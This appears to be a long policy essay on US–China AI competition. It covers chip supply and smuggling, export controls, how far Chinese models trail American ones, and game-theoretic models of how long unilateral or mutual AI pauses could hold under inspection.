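A limit that covers only some buyers may not reduce the world's compute. While memory is scarce, its supply determines how many AI chips factories can finish, and customers want more chips than that. If one developer cancels an order for 100,000 chips, Nvidia can sell them to the next customer in the queue. The total stays the same, and the cancellation helps a competitor that hasn't slowed down. In a glut, a cancelled order would be more likely to reduce the number of chips made.

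Chips already in use can also be resold. American restrictions in November 2026 made it harder for data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese companies, and operators with Chinese tenants are now reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The restrictions may reduce China's share of computing power, but the buyers will presumably keep using the chips. An agreement meant to slow AI everywhere would have to limit chip production or cover nearly everyone who can afford a large order of chips.

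China's expectations for its own factories also affect when it would want to sign. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's, so if Huawei depended on Chinese memory alone, its output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at least thirteen times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

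Rhodium's scenarios for total compute, including foreign chips, vary much more. If Washington enforces strict controls on chip sales, smuggling and remote access, the gap widens to 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on how well Chinese chipmaking does. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030.

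These ratios roughly indicate when Beijing should prefer to wait. Suppose a freeze locks in the ratio on the day the two countries sign, and Beijing wants the largest expected share of their combined compute. If it signs at ten to one, its share is 9%. Under strict controls, waiting until 2030 would bring it 17% if Chinese chipmaking does well and about 6% if it does badly. Beijing should then wait if it thinks the chance of Chinese chipmaking doing well is above roughly one in three.

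A freeze at six to one would hold China's share at 14%, and Beijing should wait only if it thinks its chipmakers have a nearly four in five chance of succeeding. If Washington sells access freely, both of Rhodium's outcomes for 2030 are better for China than six to one, so Beijing should wait however its factories perform. This calculation is not Rhodium's, and it leaves out much of what the two governments care about. But it suggests that strict controls could make an early freeze more attractive to Beijing, provided that Beijing doubts its own chipmakers.

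Washington, by contrast, should want to sign early if it expects its lead to shrink. If it expects strict controls to widen the lead, it may prefer to wait as well. Both governments can therefore delay, each believing that the other will be weaker in 2030.

Waiting is also worth less to a government that thinks the most important advances will come soon. Rhodium writes that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. A government that expected this in 2027 would gain little by waiting for factories that mature in 2030. Qian says Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to arrive slowly. If Chinese leaders expect the same, they have more reason to be patient.

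### Counting the chips

The concentration of the chip industry gives Washington leverage, and it would also make an agreement easier to check. Inspectors could start with the few factories that make nearly all advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, and compare their output with what data centres report. Chips are harder to hide than software because they need buildings, power and cooling.

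Cottier and Bye showed that outsiders can estimate a site's computing capacity without access to it. They bought satellite images of Horinger, measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, and calculated how much heat it could remove. That implied 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours around moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

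Their method is good at finding large sites but poor at estimating how many chips they hold. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, about a fourfold range. Estimates for the whole country vary even more, and Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. A treaty would need declarations and access to buildings and factories, including those of SMIC and CXMT, whose output American sales records don't cover.

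Many chips are already missing from the official count. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If each performed like an H100, together they would equal about half of Huawei's output for 2026. Nanos and colleagues, who cover a longer period and measure chips by power use, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

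Some chips reach China by ordinary routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace university purchases and shipments through neighbouring countries. According to filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

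Chips are hard to track after a sale, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. An inspector would have the same difficulty tracing chips, and the owner would be less cooperative.

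Large-scale smuggling leaves traces. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures never match exactly, because countries record origins and destinations differently, and many servers contain no AI chips. But Nanos and colleagues note that the average prices of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, fit AI systems much better than ordinary ones. Washington can use such evidence to detect that somebody is cheating, but not to locate the chips.

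Chinese companies can also train models on chips they rent abroad. Megaspeed put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which was generally legal. Negotiators of a freeze would have to decide whether such chips count towards the limit of the country where they are located, the country whose company owns them, or the country whose company uses them. If only location counted, China could obey the freeze at home and expand its computing abroad. Counting only by use would require inspectors to get customer records from cloud companies all over the world.

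The US government has begun to treat rented chips more like exported ones. In November, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule took effect on November 19, so it is too early to estimate its results. One gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States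 and use them from abroad.

### Chips in exchange for restraint

If China wants chips and the United States wants restraint, the two could trade. In the example with 100 and 10 units, suppose the United States sells China 10 units and both countries then freeze their compute. The United States has 90 units and China has 20, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 4.5:1. China has doubled its compute in return for a promise to stop there, and the United States still has a large lead.

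The best-known plan for such a trade is Chips for Peace, which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. O'Keefe intended the United States and its allies to lead it. The plan suits a country with no frontier developers better than it suits China, which would have to restrain companies that are only months behind the frontier.

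The United States could offer China a large amount of computing power in a bargain. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. In return for licensing those sales, the US government received a fee but no promise about how Chinese companies would develop AI.

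Such a trade is awkward because it would give China equipment that speeds up AI in exchange for a promise to slow down. China could take delivery and then break its promise, and Washington could not get the chips back. Selling the chips in instalments would reduce this risk, because each shipment could depend on China's conduct since the last one. Renting them out would reduce it further, because an American cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes. Washington could therefore stop the remote access in Rhodium's first scenario at any time, but for the same reason Beijing might not value it much.

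In November 2026, people were already debating heatedly whether the United States should sell chips to China at all. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Opponents of sales regard advanced chips as military technology, useful for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. They argue that a chip sold to a Chinese company is in effect available to the Chinese army, because the government expects civilian industry to serve military needs. They add that Beijing has spent more than $200 billion since 2014 trying to build its own chip industry and has failed, so the United States should not make up the shortfall.

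Supporters of selling chips to China see AI as an ordinary if transformative technology, like electricity, and think the country whose products everyone else builds on will win. They argue that cutting China off would make American companies poorer and push China to replace them, as it did in solar panels and electric cars. They expect sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products.

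Epoch AI's forecasts weaken the fear that China will quickly replace American chips, since even optimistic assumptions leave Huawei far behind in 2030. The forecasts are less informative about the 2030s, when years of guaranteed demand at home could have made Chinese chipmakers much stronger. Chip sales may also fail to keep China dependent. In their own account of the case for sales, Lee and Thompson report that several Chinese analysts told them the government does not want its companies to rely on American chips. The government may buy enough to get through the shortage while it continues to build replacements, in which case American leverage would fade just when an agreement depended on it.

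A slowdown also gives Washington a reason to keep withholding chips from China. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China too. In their view, chip controls can do that without Beijing's consent. If the United States sold China chips to win its agreement, it could no longer withhold those chips to slow China. Washington could instead keep the controls until China signed and began to comply, and then relax them step by step. But Washington would have to treat the controls as part of a negotiation over AI safety, and so far it has relaxed them for revenue and tightened them after scandals.

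Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges the assumption behind all of these plans, that whoever controls chips controls the pace of AI. It argues that smugglers get round the controls, that developers can improve models through better algorithms instead of more hardware, and that the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely a country uses it. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite American restrictions. It recommends limits at several points at once, including compute thresholds for training, checks on who rents cloud compute, and controls on what users can ask of powerful models.

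The smuggling objection has become harder to dismiss since Chatham House published it in April, although Washington has also closed some of the routes. The objection about algorithms is more serious for a slowdown agreement. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the public frontier, yet Chinese companies have perhaps a sixth of America's compute. If they can stay that close with so much less hardware, a deal that limited only chips would leave much of the race unaffected.

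American chips would still be worth something to China in a deal. DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. Chinese developers still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, and if the filings are right, Moonshot's rented servers suggest that they will go to some trouble to get it. They may also be close behind American developers partly because they can learn from American models, an advantage that would shrink if the Americans stopped releasing better ones.

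## How long the leading country could pause alone

If the United States paused alone, China could take much more or much less time to catch up than the length of the American lead. People who say "if we slow down, they overtake us" often treat a lead of a few months as the longest possible pause. But if Chinese models are three months behind, catching up could take China much longer than three months, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops. It could also take almost no time if China stole the leading models.

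### How far behind Chinese models are

The capability lag is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

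Most newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best American models are closed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, or eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. For offensive hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this lag has changed little since.

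Raschka's estimate of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest general estimate, but it depends heavily on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lag at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

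Other comparisons show hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed, and Caixin Global (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up, and a test stops separating models once they all do well on it. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks to judge models from every period, because each benchmark is a product of its era.

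How far Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, trailed American models depends on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that its headline results seemed to put it level with American models only one to seven weeks older. Raschka's method put it 95 days behind. The same month, American and British government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That gap did not last. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three of AISI's simulated networks.

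These figures cover only released models. Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns. The true American lead is therefore probably longer than released models show, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

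### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a country planning a pause needs to know what would happen to the gap once it stopped. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes knowledge that spies or returning researchers bring home, and *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

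Gan makes a similar division between the follower's own research and diffusion, meaning progress it gets from the leader's work. In the simplest version of Gan's model, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, called a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, called δ. A follower far behind has a lot to copy and moves fast, but as it draws level there is less left to copy. If G is the gap when the leader halts, the catch-up time in months is

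T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If the gap is 100 points, both countries were gaining 16.7 points a month. A catch-up time of 12 months requires u to be about 3.9. Each month, diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. The formula gives ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or 12 months. The table shows how the gap shrinks after the leader stops.

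| Months since the halt | Gap left (points) | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, and needs another six for the rest.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both inputs to this calculation. Gan took them from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to estimate that diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress. Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured this share. The formula is still useful because it shows how the length of a safe pause depends on that share. The next table applies it to other lags.

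| Capability lag | No diffusion | Half of progress from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |

How long China would take to catch up depends on how much of its progress is diffusion from the United States. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that most advances in either country quickly reach the other, by ordinary means or by theft. If so, the right-hand column is closer to the truth. But laboratories with little compute can also keep up by using it more efficiently, according to Epoch AI. To the extent that Chinese laboratories have found their own efficient methods, an American pause would slow them little, and the catch-up time would be closer to the lag.

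The simple formula also assumes that the follower's own research continues at a constant pace, but that research would speed up as the follower got more chips and better models to help with it. In Gan's fuller model, which includes this acceleration, the diffusion share must be 81% to give the same 12 months.

Even if China overtook a paused America, it might not stay ahead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting, because its stock of chips kept growing during the pause and the follower, once in front, had nobody to copy. This would do little to reassure a government that feared what China might do with a temporary lead.

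### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the six-month example, that speed is 3.4 points a month, or about a fifth of the leader's original speed. If the leader goes slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

The United States could slow down and stay ahead, but its lead might become too short to be useful. At half speed, the American lead in the example would shrink from 100 points to about 37 and stay there. If the United States then discovered a serious danger and had to stop completely, China would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. At a quarter of full speed, the lead would shrink until China could close it in about six weeks.

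Gan also uses a fuller model to convert this minimum speed into compute. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research moves at 13% of the leader's full pace. Gan assumes that a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so the leader could match that pace with less than 2% of its usual research compute. Research would then use about 0.86% of the leader's total compute, compared with 50% at full speed. Parrack makes a similar assumption about real companies and estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. This advantage is far smaller than the one in Gan's example, which suggests that the leader might need to maintain much more than a fifth of its full speed.

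Parrack nevertheless thinks that the United States has room to slow down, because its much larger stock of chips is a bigger advantage than a few months' lead in research. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. Slowing down might also delay progress less than it seems. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, and steadier work might have avoided some of these.

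The method of slowing matters too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several rules that Washington could impose on American companies without waiting for China. One would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

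Gan simulated both kinds of rule against a follower that keeps racing. A rule that allotted 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 41%. A rule requiring the use of older models raised it from 80% to 87%. Such a rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up then. A complete 12-month pause spent on safety research lowered the chance to 29%.

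The starting figure of 80% comes from a scenario near the pessimistic end of Gan's range. The results also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, and the follower also finishes, the 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The leader may then be able to pause alone without making the world much safer.

### What modest safety measures cost

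Most safety laws under discussion would slow a company far less than any of these rules. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) estimates the cost of such laws, mainly those in California and New York. These require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

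Alexander estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that a company might spend training its next model. People at AI laboratories told him to multiply by ten, to 1%, because complexity, staff and delay cost more than the tests themselves. He added another 1% for likely later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2% added, a country that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as large.

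Alexander also estimated that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in compute adds the same amount of time, a 2% cost sets the leader back by three to six days, which is trivial even if the other country is only three months behind. The 2% figure is rough, and Alexander considers the possibility that it is off by a factor of ten. A 20% cost would mean a delay of one to two months, which would matter in a close race. He argues that people worried about China should worry more about chip sales, which could cut the American advantage in compute to about two to one.

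Some safety rules may even protect the lead. The California law requires companies to report how they keep unreleased weights from being copied or altered. The measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for a spy to get in.

### Why security may have to come first

Diffusion is gradual in Gan's model, but stealing an AI model's weights closes the gap at once. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks such theft could leave the leader unable to slow down at all. He explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speaking as a private citizen (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

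Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He expects developers would probably lose control of their systems at some point if progress were that fast, so they will need to slow down. But if a laboratory held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the techniques for building it. China could then have the same system and be less cautious with it. The American laboratory would have to keep going even if it saw its own models becoming dangerous.

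He therefore wants laboratories to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Pausing with weak security is risky, but today's models would be less dangerous if stolen than the ones he expects within a year. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress leaves Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

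Gan's figures support Christiano's point that theft would end the pause, but they also suggest that a theft might not decide the race. In the six-month example, a theft on the first day would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to zero. If the United States then returned to full speed, it would pull ahead again, because China's own research would still be much slower. China would gain more if the stolen model was itself a good AI researcher, as Christiano expects, though it would still have to run the model on fewer chips.

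A harder problem for the proposal is that the security work could take too long. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, writes that frontier laboratories are not on track to withstand a hostile state and would probably need help. If the work took two years, it would take longer than every catch-up time in the table above. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a more demanding condition, that the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready. Nobody knows how long that would take, so a country acting alone could not promise to wait for it.

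### How much room there is

China's released models trail American ones by about three months, so the United States could pause for at least three months before China caught up, or about six if 80% of Chinese progress comes from diffusion. If Sullivan's estimate of a six-month lag is closer, perhaps because of unreleased models, the range is six to 12 months. These figures hold only if nobody steals the leading models. They also measure the time until China catches up, and a cautious government would restart earlier because it can't see exactly how close its rival is.

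More chips for China would shorten the time the leading country could pause. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader. Better security would reduce diffusion from the leader to the follower, and halving that diffusion adds 2.9 months to the 12. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, adds 1.5 months.

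A pause also leaves the leader less room to pause again later. In the six-month example, a leader that stopped for six months would have 31 of its original 100 points left. After six months back at full speed, it would recover to 69, enough for a second pause of about ten months.

The best time for a single pause depends on how fast AI is improving. Gan finds that the leader should pause at the start if AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, but should wait until about month 15 if it takes 36 months. Christiano's fear of theft is a reason to pause early in either case, because there would be much more to steal by month 15.

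## When a mutual pause would hold, and for how long

A mutual pause can last longer than one the United States takes alone, because China isn't catching up in the meantime. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, hardly better than the 29% for a pause by the leader alone. But a mutual pause can continue after 12 months, when a lone leader would have to restart. Gan puts the risk at 7% for a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3% for one of 36. However, if the first country to finish can't end the danger from the other's AI, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is still 79%.

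In Gan's game, a country gets 3.2 if it advances alone, 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so each would have a reason to cheat on a pause. Gan therefore adds monitoring to the game and asks how much would keep both countries from cheating, and whether they would pay for it.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. The level of monitoring, m, is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme if there were one. At m = 0.1, they would take ten months on average to discover it.

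A finding is useful only if it comes within the *response window*, w, which is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before its position is lost. If China is the cheat, Gan sets the window equal to China's catch-up time, minus any time the United States needs to restart. When a finding comes within the window, the honest country restarts and the two race, an outcome worth 1.0 to each. When it comes later or not at all, the cheat gets 3.2.

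The chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). Against an honest rival, cheating is therefore worth on average

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

To deter cheating, this must be no more than the 2.5 a country gets by complying. Rearranging gives

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

Compared with a race, a successful cheat gains 2.2 and a mutual pause gains 1.5. Gan calls the logarithm of the ratio of these two gains the temptation to break out, written ξ. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month.

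Inspections can deter cheating even if inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough because discovery takes 1.5 away from a cheat's payoff, while success adds only 0.7.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so it will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The rate that deters cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months (using unrounded figures). Gan calls this the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds, and the countries do better to race.

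Monitoring can deter a rational government from cheating more easily than it can stop a determined one. At the minimum rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which many governments would find alarming. Gan's formulas imply that even if the two countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a cheat with a 12-month window would still succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10% would take more than three times the monitoring they would pay for.

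### Why the window shrinks

While both countries honor a pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, close to the recent pace worldwide, and that research capacity doubles every 12 months. If China started cheating in the second year of a pause, it would start with the same capability it had on the first day but far more chips.

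| Month when China starts to cheat | Months to reach the paused American level | Findings a month needed to deter it | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries would renew the agreement at month 18, when it is worth more than a race (valued at 1.0), but not at month 24, when it is worth less. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that no level of monitoring both deters cheating and is worthwhile. A government watching only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change during this time.

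Inspectors therefore have to detect breaches faster as the pause continues. If they take ten months to notice a breach, that is soon enough on the first day, when China needs 12 months to catch up, but too late a year later, when it needs 8.6. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty distinguished collecting information, judging how much a breach mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. In an AI pause, all three would have to fit within the months China needs to catch up. If the honest country needs one month to restart its research, cooperation holds until month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two, cooperation holds until month 10.9.

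A fixed end date gives some protection against cheating. If the pause is due to end before a secret programme could catch up, cheating can narrow the leader's lead but not erase it. Gan lists an earlier scheduled restart among the possible remedies. Two governments could go further and agree to a series of short pauses, but each would have to be shorter than the one before. In Gan's example, a pause starting on the first day would have to end within just under 12 months, and one starting a year later within about eight and a half.

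### What would move the date

Gan's date of 18.9 months is sensitive to several inputs. The table shows how far each change moves it.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
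| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | Never holds |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |

At half the cost, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than the one they start with.

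Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan otherwise assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If an agreement required the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk with a 36-month mutual pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

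Judging from Gan's equations, slower chip growth would probably have a larger effect. The follower's research capacity roughly triples by month 18.9. If compute doubled only once a year, that would take about 38 months, longer than the 36-month pause. If neither country added chips, the window would stay at its original length and the agreement could last as long as its other conditions held. But Beijing would probably refuse to freeze chips at the current ratio.

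*AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted in September 2026, proposes a treaty that would keep every developer two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, which it defines as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or enable biological attacks. The proposal is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The margin is long so that developers would still be at least one year away even if the estimate were badly wrong.

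Gan's pause holds capability fixed and lets the window, or time to danger, shrink. The essay would instead hold the window fixed by cutting the permitted number of chips or deleting the strongest models whenever it became too short. That would be safer, but a much harder agreement to sign. The essay suggests that companies destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models, which were among their most valuable products.

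### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never agree to that much monitoring at Gan's original price. They could at half the price, but the formula implies that the agreement would hold for only about five months.

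If the countries are equal in capability too, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, so whether an agreement holds, and for how long, depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can hold at Gan's price, but if it takes a 12-month lead, an agreement holds for about a year.

These results are discouraging for the two countries today. China's three-month lag suggests that it could catch a paused United States in about six months. If so, the window is already shorter than the critical one, and at Gan's monitoring cost, a pause starting now could not hold even on the first day. It could hold if the lag were six months, or with either lag if monitoring cost less. This comparison applies Gan's illustrative payoffs to a much earlier stage of AI than Gan models, so it does not settle whether a pause is possible. It does suggest that waiting for the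 two countries to become more equal could make an agreement harder to keep.

Unequal prospects have a similar effect. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a contested race, the date shifts from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it shifts to month 2.9. The follower then gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat. If the leader expects only 45%, the date is later, at month 25.7. A side deal that gave China a larger share of the benefits might therefore help keep the pause, as long as it didn't also speed up Chinese research.

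Washington might also be the one to cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that China always has 12 months to answer an American breach, but American chips would be accumulating too. If a secret American programme is decisive once it matches a full-speed programme's first 12 months of progress, China's time to respond shrinks faster than America's, and the date falls to month 12.4. An agreement designed only to catch Chinese cheating could therefore fail because China no longer had time to catch American cheating.

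### Whether governments would behave as the game assumes

The dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and on what counts as losing the lead. Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes it, even though an overtaken leader still finishes first in Gan's own simulation. A Chinese breach would be decisive only if Beijing could use a temporary lead, perhaps in a cyber conflict, before the United States recovered. If all that matters is who finishes first, the United States could respond much later.

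Even with enough monitoring to sustain a mutual pause, racing remains a stable outcome. If Beijing expects Washington to cheat, it does better to cheat as well, and the same is true for Washington. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where each side does better to cooperate only if it expects the other to. At the minimum rate of monitoring, complying is worth exactly as much as cheating when the rival complies. Any doubt about the rival then makes cheating the better choice, because a country that is already advancing won't be left behind if the other cheats.

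With more monitoring, a country could comply without being sure that its rival will. With a 12-month window and 0.045 findings a month, Gan's payoffs imply that a country should comply if it thinks its rival is even slightly more than 50% likely to do so. The extra monitoring uses up most of the gain from cooperating, but it would make the agreement much less fragile.

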